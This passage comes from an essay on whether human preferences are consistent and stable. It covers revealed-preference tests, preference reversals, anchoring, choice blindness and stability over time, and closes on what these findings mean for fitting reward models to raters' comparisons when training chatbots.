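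The generalised axiom of revealed preference extends this idea to longer chains. Suppose a person chose the first basket when she could afford the second, the second when she could afford the third, and so on. Under the axiom, she cannot have chosen the last basket when the first cost less than it did. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when some utility function in which more is better fits them all.

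Few people pass perfectly, so researchers measure how badly someone fails. Afriat's index is the largest fraction of a person's budgets at which the contradictions disappear. With slightly less than $9 to spend in the first week, the postal worker could not have afforded the second basket, and her choices would not have contradicted each other. Her score is therefore 0.9, where 1 is perfect consistency.

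Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used this index with 1,182 Dutch adults from a panel designed to represent the country's Dutch-speaking population. Each divided points between two accounts 25 times, at exchange rates that varied. In one round, for example, giving up one point in the first account might add two to the second. Participants knew that the computer would pay out only one account, with an equal chance of either. Putting every point in the account with the better rate therefore risked earning nothing, while putting equal amounts in both guaranteed the same payment either way. The computer picked one of the 25 rounds and paid €0.25 for each point in the selected account.

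The average score was 0.881, so the researchers had to shrink budgets by about 12% on average to remove a participant's contradictions. People who were older, had less education or had lower incomes scored a few points lower on average. In an earlier laboratory study with 50 rounds, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954.

Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15 to 19% more wealth when the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, even after adjusting for income, education and several other differences. They interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. The correlation suggests that the scores reflect more than skill with a computer mouse, but it doesn't establish that this ability leads to wealth, since managing a household's savings may itself make people better at this kind of task.

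A person can get a perfect score and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point in the first account, whatever its price, is perfectly consistent with a utility function that values only that account. But both accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever the first was more expensive, she could have had the same chance of a larger payout by putting everything in the second. To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each decision, with the accounts and prices swapped, and tested the combined set. The average score fell to 0.733.

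They also point out that people may score well because they follow a simple rule to cope with a confusing task. Someone who always splits her points equally makes choices that fit a utility function, but the function may describe her rule better than it describes what she wants. A high score therefore shows that someone was nearly consistent over 25 similar decisions about small sums, but not that the same function would rank her job against her friendships.

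In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum used checkout records for 494 households from four grocery stores in a city in the American Midwest between 1991 and 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 households broke the axiom at least once.

They measured each violation by how much money a trader could extract from it. A trader could buy the first basket for $8 at the second week's prices and sell it to the postal worker for the $10 she paid in the first week. He could also buy the second basket for $9 at the first week's prices and sell it to her for the $12 she paid in the second. His profit would be $2 + $3 = $5, or about 23% of the $22 she spent. The violation is milder by Afriat's index, with a shortfall of only 10%, because that index measures the smallest percentage cut in her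 budgets that would remove the contradiction.

The money-pump index averaged about 6% for the real households, or about $12.80 of their average $213 monthly food spending. Echenique and colleagues found that errors in the recorded prices, which usually omitted coupons, could account for every violation. They acknowledge that their test tends to miss real violations. Still, they could reject consistency for about 5% of the violations only after assuming errors a fifth as large.

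The low figure is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the trader's profit depends on how much prices change as well as how much purchases do. When prices hardly change, even an erratic shopper can't lose much. Echenique and colleagues also simulated 494 households that divided their spending at random, and only three or four broke the axiom, far fewer than among the real households. They reply that random spending can look nearly rational and is a poor benchmark. That is reasonable, but it also means that the 98 real households that passed gave little evidence of having a stable utility function.

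### Why simpler animals might be more consistent

Stanovich claims that other animals largely satisfy the axioms but humans often break them. In the passage that *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces, he says humans are often "less rational than bees in an axiomatic sense". He attributes this to bees' simpler minds rather than better reasoning, and gives three reasons why the axioms are easier for a creature with a simpler mind to follow.

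In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often refuse small offers because they think them unfair, whereas one research team reported that chimpanzees accepted any offer that gave them something. A person who refuses $2 from a mean partner but accepts it from a friend looks inconsistent if the experimenter counts only the money, but her choices can be consistent if she cares about both money and fairness.

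People also choose things for what they symbolise. The smoker might refuse a cigarette on the anniversary of her father's death from lung disease and accept an identical one the next day. Bees presumably don't distinguish between drops of nectar by what they symbolise.

Stanovich's third reason is the struggle between levels of preference, which he thinks makes people's choices less stable. A bee has no such struggle because it has no wish to want different flowers. If he is right, people should be least consistent about things they wish they didn't want. An experimenter could test this by giving smokers repeated choices among cigarettes, snacks and small sums of money, and comparing those who want to lose the craving with those who don't. Stanovich also suggests that people who rely only on quick, intuitive thinking may be more consistent than people who mix it with reflection.

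The evidence on animals is less one-sided than his comparison implies. Two of the studies that Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed had many choices per individual and no screening. In one, four of 12 birds significantly violated the inequalities for transitive choice, while in the other, none of five humans did. The samples are tiny and the tasks differed, so the results don't show that birds are less consistent than people. But they make it unsafe to assume that an animal without second-order preferences will have orderly first-order ones.

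### Is there a single scale of value in the brain?

Some neuroscientists have looked for something like utility in the brain. For *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different juices in varying amounts. From these choices, they worked out how much of one juice a monkey valued as much as a given amount of another. They found neurons in a region just above the eyes whose firing varied with the value of a juice on this scale, regardless of where it appeared on the screen or which movement the monkey made to get it.

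In *The Root of All Value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed brain scans of people choosing among goods such as food and money. They argued that activity in one region at the front of the brain follows the value of very different goods on a single scale, which they called a "common currency". If the smoker's brain works this way, it converts the cigarette and the walk with friends into the same units before she chooses.

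Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) disagreed in *The Case against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)*. Researchers infer value from choices and then look for brain activity that rises and falls with it, but that activity could instead reflect one of the many other things that vary with value, such as attention or how vigorously the person is about to act. Hayden and Niv proposed that the brain may often learn directly what to do in a situation, without first giving each option a value. The smoker on the bench outside work might reach for the packet because she has learned to do that there.

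The neurons in the monkey experiment are good evidence that some brains, in some tasks, carry signals closely related to value. They are weaker evidence that the brain uses one scale for everything, because choosing between two juices is much easier than choosing between a career and a friendship. Even a common scale would not guarantee a stable utility function, because the smoker's brain could use the same scale for cigarettes and walks every evening but value them differently on Friday than on Monday.

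## Whether preferences stay the same, or are formed when asked

Preferences can be unstable in three ways. They can differ between occasions, as when a smoker prefers a walk to a cigarette on Monday but a cigarette to a walk on Friday. They can depend on the wording of the question or the method of asking, so that her answer changes within a minute. They can also hold for years and then change.

Evidence that preferences are stable in one way tells us little about whether they are stable in others. A woman who smokes every Friday and never on a Monday might keep that up for forty years. Another person might always choose one bet over a second, yet always put a higher price on the second. Each answer would be repeatable, but her choice would always contradict her prices.

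Changes in preference that come from the wording of a question or the method of asking it are the hardest to reconcile with a utility function, because the options and the date stay the same. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, gives the example of Smith, who favours a medical treatment when told it cures 80% of people, but not when told it fails to cure 20%. Because of such findings, many psychologists think people often construct a preference when they answer or choose, instead of retrieving one from memory.

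### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. One bet in each pair was fairly safe and the other was a long shot with a larger prize. A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records how one male student responded to the following pair, with prizes in points that he could later exchange for money:

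| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result | His selling prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 | 400 | 100 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | 1,600 | 150 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |

He chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times. But when the experimenter asked for the lowest price he would accept for each bet, he always wanted more for the long shot.

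If his choices and his final prices expressed a single ranking, it would be circular. He prices the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400, which ranks the long shot higher, but he chooses the safe bet over the long shot. The experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him exchange it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 400. He would have lost 150 points without playing either bet.

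He had a reason to state his prices honestly. A roulette wheel determined the offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he received the offer, and otherwise he played the bet. He could miss a sale he would have liked by asking too much, or sell a bet for less than it was worth to him by asking too little.

In the first of three experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic, 173 male students chose between imaginary bets and priced them. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they chose the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. They then tried to explain the results with a model in which each student has a true preference but sometimes makes a mistake when choosing or pricing, but no error rates fit. In the third experiment, 14 students played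 for real money after long instructions and repeated chances to reconsider. Six always made the predicted reversal and five sometimes did.

The researchers think that people who price an attractive bet start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. In the first experiment, prices for safe bets averaged 7 cents below the average winnings, while prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The second experiment supports the idea that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. Across 49 pairs, the relative size of the prizes affected which bet people would pay more for but not which they chose, while the relative size of the losses affected choices but not prices. One student said his assessment of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared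 with something".

The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how the money pump worked, and two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

Economists suspected a flaw in the experiments. Grether and Plott's *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". But according to Collins and James (2015), the reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes in method. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also reports reversals in Las Vegas, with losing bets as well as winning ones.

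In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied how incentives, repetition, feedback and markets affect preference reversals. Collins and James credit these factors with making reversals less frequent. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went in both directions about equally often, as we would expect from ordinary mistakes.

A reversal need not mean that anyone's preferences are cyclic. Suppose we offer the student a choice between the long shot and 450 points for certain. His price of 550 implies that he should take the long shot. If he takes the points, his choices contain no cycle, and he put too high a price on the long shot. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, conclude that reversals happen mainly because people overprice long shots. They argue that people give payoffs more weight when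 pricing than when choosing, because prices and payoffs are both in money. The student may then have one transitive set of preferences when he chooses and another when he prices, and an observer who wants to know the student's utility function has to decide which set to use.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

The most that people say they would pay for a product can also depend on an unrelated number. In a study that Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec describe in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2006), business students considered products such as wine, chocolates, books and computer equipment, worth between $10 and $100. The researchers first asked each student whether she would buy a product at a price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, so a student whose number ended in 34 was asked about paying $34. They then asked for the most she would pay.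 Students with higher digits tended to name higher amounts.

Once a student had put a value on one thing, she scaled her other values sensibly to match. The researchers call this combination of an arbitrary first value and consistent later ones "coherent arbitrariness". Suppose one student says she would pay $10 for an ordinary wine and $15 for a better one, and another says $30 and $45. Both rank the wines the same way and value the better one 50% more. An economist could fit a utility function to either student's answers. But if they had to choose between $20 and the better wine, the first would take the money and the second would take the wine, perhaps only because their social security numbers differ.

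Tests for contradictions within one session, like the budget experiments, would detect nothing wrong with either student. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec warn that such a pattern can create an illusion of order, as if stable preferences lay behind it. Their six experiments covered simple experiences as well as products.

*Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes experiments in which people consistently paid more to avoid the worse of two pains. But the amount they would pay to avoid a given pain depended on how much money they had been given and which other pain they were comparing it with. Someone might pay 20p to avoid a pain in one part of the experiment and 40p to avoid the same pain a few minutes later.

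The size of the effect is uncertain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) used a similar procedure with everyday goods and found only weak effects of the arbitrary number. Even a strong effect doesn't make all of a person's preferences arbitrary. The students seem to have known which wine they thought was better, but they lacked a firm rate of exchange between wine and money. A utility function needs those rates as well as the rankings.

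### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people were shown 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed 11% of the swaps at once and another 9% when they saw the face they had originally chosen. The total rises to a third if it includes everyone who later said that something had seemed odd. In the remaining cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made. In an earlier experiment of this kind, some people cited details that only the rejected face had, such as her earrings. Supermarket customers who tasted jams or smelled teas also detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and fewer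 than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

The 40 participants later chose again from the same pairs, this time with no swaps. They picked the same face as before in 93.3% of the pairs that had not been swapped, but in only 56.6% of the swapped pairs. When they had missed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so they chose the face they had first rejected more often than the one they had first chosen. When they rated the faces one at a time at the end, they rated the originally chosen face higher than the other by an average of 1.2 points out of 10 in the ordinary pairs and 0.2 in the swapped pairs.

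The swap seems to have changed what people preferred, at least for the length of the experiment. But participants who accepted the wrong face also invented reasons for liking it, so the shift could have come from those reasons as much as from the belief that they had chosen it. Attractiveness is also an easy case for shifting preferences, because the experimenters had picked pairs of faces that were neither very alike nor very different, and nothing in the participants' lives depended on the answer. Johansson and colleagues concede in their 2011 chapter that no trick of social psychology would alter a preference for cake over death, the choice an inquisitor offers heretics in the Eddie Izzard routine that opens the chapter.

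### Does choosing change a preference by itself?

Psychologists had claimed since the 1950s that people come to like what they choose. In the usual experiment, a person rates some paintings, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates them all again. She typically rates the chosen painting higher than before and the rejected one lower.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this can happen even if her preferences never change, because no single rating measures a preference perfectly. Suppose she slightly prefers the first painting but happens to rate the two equally. Her choice and her second rating will both tend to reveal the preference, even if neither affects the other. Chen and Risen had some participants rate the paintings twice before choosing, and the gap between the ratings still widened in favour of the painting that people later chose.

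Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, avoided this problem by deciding at random what people would choose. One lottery, for example, gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Half the participants first chose between lotteries like this one and plainly worse versions, for instance with a top prize 20 pence lower. The other half saw plainly better versions. Almost everyone took the better lottery, so the first group chose the original lotteries and the second group rejected them, for reasons that revealed nothing about their tastes.

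Everyone then chose between each original lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. If choosing something makes people like it, the first group should have picked the original lotteries more often.

The researchers preregistered their design and analysis and paid participants according to one of their choices. They analysed 586 people, after excluding 132 who had picked a plainly worse lottery at least once. Out of eight choices, the first group picked the original lottery 6.05 times on average, the second group 6.02 times, and a third group, who had not seen the original lotteries before, 6.06 times. Adding the excluded participants back made no difference. The sample size gave the study a good chance of detecting an effect somewhat smaller than the average in earlier psychological studies.

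This is strong evidence that merely choosing a lottery doesn't make people prefer it, but it doesn't contradict the experiment with faces. Someone who takes £4.70 over £4.50 knows why she did, so she doesn't need to infer that she likes the lottery. She may infer that she likes a face if she is holding a photograph she believes she chose, because she has no such explanation for that choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic point out that they did not test choices in which people give up something they value, which might change preferences in another way.

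### Asking again later

Researchers usually measure stability over time with a retest correlation. It is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 if their earlier answers don't help predict their later ones. It can fail to show a change that everyone shares. If three smokers rate their wish to quit at 2, 4 and 6, and a year later at 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1 even though all three ratings have risen.

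A low correlation is also ambiguous, because answers contain errors. Under simple assumptions,

observed correlation = reliability of the measure × correlation between the true preferences,

where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. An observed correlation of 0.4 could come from preferences that never moved and a measure with a reliability of 0.4. It could equally come from a better measure, with a reliability of 0.8, and preferences that correlate at only 0.5.

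The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that some survey answers do not reflect any preference. He studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave matters such as housing and electric power to private business, even though the interviewers had invited them to say they had no opinion.

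Converse found that answers in 1956 predicted those in 1960 about as well as they predicted those in 1958. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the correlation should have been lower over the longer gap. For example, if opinions drift so that the correlation over two years is 0.5, over four years it should be about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But if half the respondents have fixed opinions and the other half answer at random each time, it will be 0.5 over any period. Converse concluded from this pattern that something like this mixture was present. Later writers have called the random answers "non-attitudes".

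Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the same pattern would appear if everyone had a fixed opinion and the questions were too vague to measure it well. Correlations alone can't settle this disagreement. In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman developed a third account, in which people have several considerations for and against a policy and answer from whichever come to mind. A person's considerations would then be stable, but she would form a preference about housing policy only when someone asked for one.

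Measures of economic preferences raise the same difficulty. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave people many measures of risk-taking, and some participants repeated them months later. People's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks were largely stable. Their behaviour in tasks with real payments was less stable and only weakly related to those descriptions. Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter (2015) looked at risk, time and social preferences in developing countries. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) reports that they found very little stability in individuals' preferences over the years, except in social preferences that people reported in surveys. Chuang and Schechter blame the experimental measures, which they think work badly in those settings.

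They may be right, but the stability of self-descriptions doesn't settle the question either. A man who has thought of himself as cautious since boyhood may keep saying so whatever he does with his money. His description is a poor substitute for his choices on the choice-based reading of "preference", but it could be the better evidence on the mental reading.

### Friday's cigarette, seen from Monday

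Some changes of preference between occasions are predictable. Suppose a cigarette on Friday night would give the smoker 6 units of enjoyment that night and cost her 10 units of discomfort on Saturday. Suppose also that she counts everything after the present day at half its value. On Monday, the enjoyment and the discomfort are both in the future, so smoking on Friday is worth

½ × 6 − ½ × 10 = −2,

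and she plans not to smoke. By Friday, the enjoyment is immediate and only the discomfort is discounted:

6 − ½ × 10 = 1.

She now prefers to smoke, a reversal economists call time-inconsistent discounting. On Saturday she will wish she had kept to her plan, and on Monday she will make the same plan again.

Her preference reverses because she treats today differently from every later day. Discounting the future would not cause a reversal by itself. If she instead multiplied values by 0.9 for each day of delay, smoking would be worth 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3 to her on Friday. On Monday, four days earlier, it would be worth 0.9⁴ × (−3), or about −2. The extra days shrink both values in the same proportion, so they never change which is larger.

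Her preferences on each day can satisfy all the axioms of utility theory, but no single utility function ranks Friday's options the way she does on both Monday and Friday. Her preferences are stable in another sense, because they follow the same rule every week. That rule also explains why she might pay for a commitment contract on Monday even if she has no preference about her craving.

To observe time inconsistency directly, a researcher has to ask someone on Monday whether she wants a cigarette on Friday, then ask her again on Friday. Many experiments instead ask her on a single day to choose between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. If she takes the $100 now but chooses the $110 in 31 days, this suggests that she will change her mind in a month, though she may only want the $100 now because her rent is due today, and in 30 days she may still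 be willing to wait.

### Fixed tastes in changing circumstances

George Stigler and Gary Becker gave the best-known defence of stable preferences in "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977). They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same for everyone, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and what people have learned or accumulated.

On Stigler and Becker's account, someone who listens to more classical music every year has always wanted the same thing, the appreciation of music, and practice has made her better at getting it from an hour's listening, though she may seem to have acquired a taste for it. They treated harmful addictions similarly. A smoker's basic desire for calm could stay constant while each cigarette reduces how much calm she will get from the next one, so she smokes more because calm has become harder to produce.

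The proposal has a practical advantage, because a change in price or income can be checked, while "her tastes changed" can explain any behaviour. But someone who wants to keep tastes fixed can always explain new behaviour by inventing an unobserved skill or stock of experience, much as someone can remove any cycle by describing the outcomes more finely. The theory can be tested only when the unobserved quantity also predicts something else. In later work, Becker and Kevin Murphy used the theory to predict that smokers who expect cigarette prices to rise will cut down before the increase.

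Even if the account succeeds, it shows only that very general wants, such as calm, stay the same. The smoker's preference between a cigarette and a walk still changes over the years. Hill notes that Becker himself later wrote that economists need to treat preferences as shaped by experience.

### Discovered or constructed?

Hill opens with an old story about three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Psychologists who think people construct their preferences agree with the third umpire. Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people have stable preferences but have to discover them through experience, as an umpire might learn to see pitches more clearly.

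Delaney and colleagues give an example from their own lives. One of them had never eaten celeriac and assumed she wouldn't like it, but she liked it when she tried it. On the discovery view, she had been wrong about her own tastes, and her earlier refusals were mistakes.

One experiment simulated preference discovery over a series of choices. It used ten invented goods, mostly imaginary fruits, and assigned each participant a fixed value for each one. Participants began with inaccurate guesses about these values and learned a fruit's true value only by buying it. Of the 646 people who finished, most tried most of the fruits. They reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. But their choices often settled before they had tried everything, and they were especially likely to miss fruits that were rare or that they had first guessed were low in value. On average, they also ended up too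 pessimistic about the fruits' values, because they corrected overestimates by buying the fruit but avoided fruits they underestimated.

The experimenters supplied the values, so the experiment can't show that people have undiscovered preferences outside the laboratory. It does show that settled choices are poor evidence of discovered preferences. A woman who has refused celeriac for thirty years is perfectly consistent, but she may not have discovered whether she likes it. Consistency is also poor evidence that preferences weren't constructed, because the business students' later prices were orderly too.

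To tell the two views apart, we have to compare people with different starting points. Suppose we randomly split people into two groups, then ask one group whether they would pay $2 for a packet of an unfamiliar tea and the other whether they would pay $20. Everyone then drinks the tea every day for a month, including those who expected to dislike it. If people are discovering what they already preferred, the effect of the starting price should fade, and each person's choices should come to agree with the prices they would pay. If they constructed a value at the start and have been building on it since, the difference between what the two groups would pay should last.

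The evidence is mixed. Ariely and colleagues report that the arbitrary part of their participants' valuations did not shrink with experience, which supports the view that people construct preferences when asked. Delaney and colleagues cite a study by Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker in which people made fewer choices of the kind Allais described when they repeated the task and saw the results, but not when they repeated it without feedback. That fits the view that people discover preferences they already have, though they may have been learning how gambles work rather than what they wanted.

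If the groups converged, that would not quite prove that people had discovered a preference they already had, because a month of drinking tea might create a taste for it in everyone. We could check by varying something irrelevant, such as whether people drank the tea alone or with friends. If those who drank it with friends still valued it more than the others did when drinking alone a month later, the experience would have shaped the preference as well as revealed it. Similarly, liking the celeriac at the first mouthful suggests that the taste was already there, but liking it only at the tenth could mean that the first nine created the taste.

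People may discover some preferences and form others when asked. They probably discover whether they like a new vegetable, since their sense of taste limits what they can enjoy. It is harder to believe that the student who priced the long shot had a correct price to discover. Hill argues that lacking a complete and stable ranking isn't irrational, and that people often have good reason not to have one. Ranking every pair of options would take a great deal of work, and most people will never face most of those choices.

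### Broad values and specific choices

Broad values last longer than most of the preferences in these experiments. Michele Vecchione and colleagues followed young Italian adults for eight years, measuring how important they considered each of Schwartz's basic values. Those who valued something more than their peers at the start still tended to at the end, although the average importance of some values shifted.

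Part of the difference comes from measurement. A question about how much someone values security asks her to sum up many situations, whereas one gamble is a single situation with its own distractions. Suppose answers to one gamble have a retest correlation of 0.3. If the errors are unrelated, the average of ten similar gambles will have a retest correlation of

(10 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.81,

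without anyone's preferences becoming more stable. So it would be unfair to compare a long questionnaire about values with one choice between bets and conclude that only values are real.

People probably also underestimate how much their values will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked some adults how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and asked others how much they expected theirs to change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more past change than people ten years younger predicted for the same decade of life. The researchers call this the "end of history illusion". Most of the comparisons were between different people at one time, so part of the gap could come from people exaggerating how much they have changed. But if the illusion is real, people choosing for their future selves will tend to rely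 too much on what they want today.

Stable values also leave many choices open. If the smoker ranks health among her most important values at thirty and again at fifty, she would probably choose healthy lungs over diseased ones, whoever asked and however they put the question. But that ranking doesn't determine how many evenings with friends she would give up for slightly better lungs, or how much she would pay for a packet of nicotine gum. Mentioning an irrelevant number, or asking her to price the options instead of choosing between them, can shift those answers most easily.

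## Learning human preferences as a reward function

To train a chatbot, AI developers collect many judgements of this specific, easily shifted kind. A rater reads a question and two possible answers, and says which is better. Developers then fit a reward model to these comparisons. The model works like a utility function, since it gives every possible answer a single number.

### From comparisons to scores

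Developers can ask raters to compare answers in several ways. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes an interface that lets raters call two answers about equally good. Anthropic's early interface for its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters always had to favour one answer. Almost everyone then reduces each comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, which discards how strongly the rater preferred one to the other.

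The usual way to turn these choices into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If the scores are equal, the model predicts people will choose A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the prediction rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

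The gap between two scores reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other, which may differ from how much better they think it is. If every rater finds A slightly better than B and always picks it, the best-fitting gap is infinite. If raters feel strongly but split evenly, the gap is zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers instead measure strength of preference by the risks a person would take to get one thing rather than another.

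Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons, and B beats C in 70%. The odds in each case are 70 to 30, or 7/3. Under the formula, odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of A beating C are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of about 84%.

Now suppose people do compare A with C, and C wins 70% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, each answer wins half its comparisons overall, because it wins 70% against one rival and 30% against the other. The best-fitting scores always predict each answer's total number of wins correctly, and here only equal scores do that. The model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although people split 70 to 30 on each. If nobody had compared A with C, the same model would have scored A well above C, even though most people would choose C.

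Preferences can fit poorly without forming a cycle. If A beats C 70% of the time instead of 84%, the best-fitting scores put the three options in the right order but get every percentage wrong, predicting about 64% for A over B and for B over C, and 76% for A over C.

Lambert thinks essentially none of the four axioms behind expected utility hold for the preferences developers collect, because people's preferences drift while they work, depend on framing, and can be intransitive when the task is complex. The experiments on gambles and prices support the claim about framing better than the claim about intransitivity. Lambert also suggests that preferences may be unmeasurable, citing the economist Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people have preferences over their preferences. Comparisons certainly miss these higher-order preferences. A rater who picks the more flattering answer but wishes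 she didn't care about flattery leaves the same record as one who is content to enjoy it.

### Cycles from disagreement

Reward models usually pool many people's choices, and a pool can contain a cycle even if everyone in it is consistent. Suppose three raters rank three answers:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | A | B | C |
| Second rater | B | C | A |
| Third rater | C | A | B |

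Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The academic who changed meeting places during the week had the same three rankings on different days. Condorcet described this problem for elections in the 1780s.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a case with the same proportions to explain why no single score can fit. Each pairwise preference corresponds to a difference in scores, and around any loop the differences must cancel:

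[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

Each difference would have to be the logarithm of 2 to match the pooled choices, so they would add up to about 2.08 instead. In their general model, each rater has her own utility function plus random noise, so the cycles come only from pooling.

Dong and colleagues then ask how much detail a reward model should use. The model converts each answer into a list of features before scoring it. If the features don't distinguish A from C, the model has to score them equally, so it misses a preference that people have but avoids the cycle. Finer features distinguish all three answers, but then no set of scores can fit the cycle. In tests on data including people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Fitting a separate score for each rater would remove the cycle, but it would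 leave far less data for each fit.

### Models that allow cycles

Another option is to let the model represent the cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the ordinary score and add a second part:

P(A chosen over B) = logistic function of [r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B)]

The second part always satisfies c(A, B) = −c(B, A). In its simplest version, the model places every answer on a circle and makes c(A, B) proportional to the sine of the angle from A to B. If A, B and C are evenly spaced, each is 120 degrees from the next, and the sine is 0.87. With 0.98 as the constant of proportionality, c(A, B) is 0.85, which the logistic function turns into 70%. This model can therefore fit the cycle exactly, whereas the single-score model had to give all three answers the same score.

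An earlier design, the General Preference Model, used only the second part. Huang and colleagues prove that it can't always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle, however complicated the cycle is. A model with a separate score can give that answer a high enough r.

They compared the three designs on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether a model can pick a correct answer out of four. The table shows average accuracy for two underlying language models, taking the better of two versions wherever they tried two:

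| | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Score plus cyclic part | 57.6% | 71.0% |

Their model beat the single score by 1.7 points on the smaller language model and by 0.85 on the larger one. On mathematics with the larger language model, though, the single score reached 64% and their model 60%.

These gains are weak evidence that human preferences contain cycles. Picking correct answers doesn't require cyclic preferences, and the cycles that Huang and colleagues tested directly were synthetic, built from ratings of the same answers on several qualities. They also found that the second part of their model may capture some ordinary ranking as well as cycles, so the improvement could come from a more flexible model. Cycles are probably uncommon in ordinary comparisons of answers, since they rarely appear among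 gambles not designed to produce them.

If preferences run in a cycle, no answer is best, and developers need a different target for training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes Nash learning, which looks for a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the example, the chatbot would give each of A, B and C a third of the time.

This compromise is reasonable for one person whose own preferences are cyclic, but poor for the three raters. Each would get their favourite answer only a third of the time, even though the chatbot could give each of them what they want. The same pooled percentages could come from either situation, so a developer who fits a cyclic model still needs to know whether individual raters have cyclic preferences or the cycle appears only when their preferences are pooled.

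### Swapped choices and swapped labels

A model of either kind takes the raters' choices as given. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the photograph card trick to test whether raters notice when someone changes their choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. Immediately after four of each person's choices, Wu presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

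The study is small and has a single author. Its margin of error, from 86% to 94%, treats the 200 swaps as independent, although each person contributed four. A swap counted as detected only if the rater explicitly wrote that this was not the answer she had picked. Nine people who never wrote this described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some raters may have noticed without saying so at the time.

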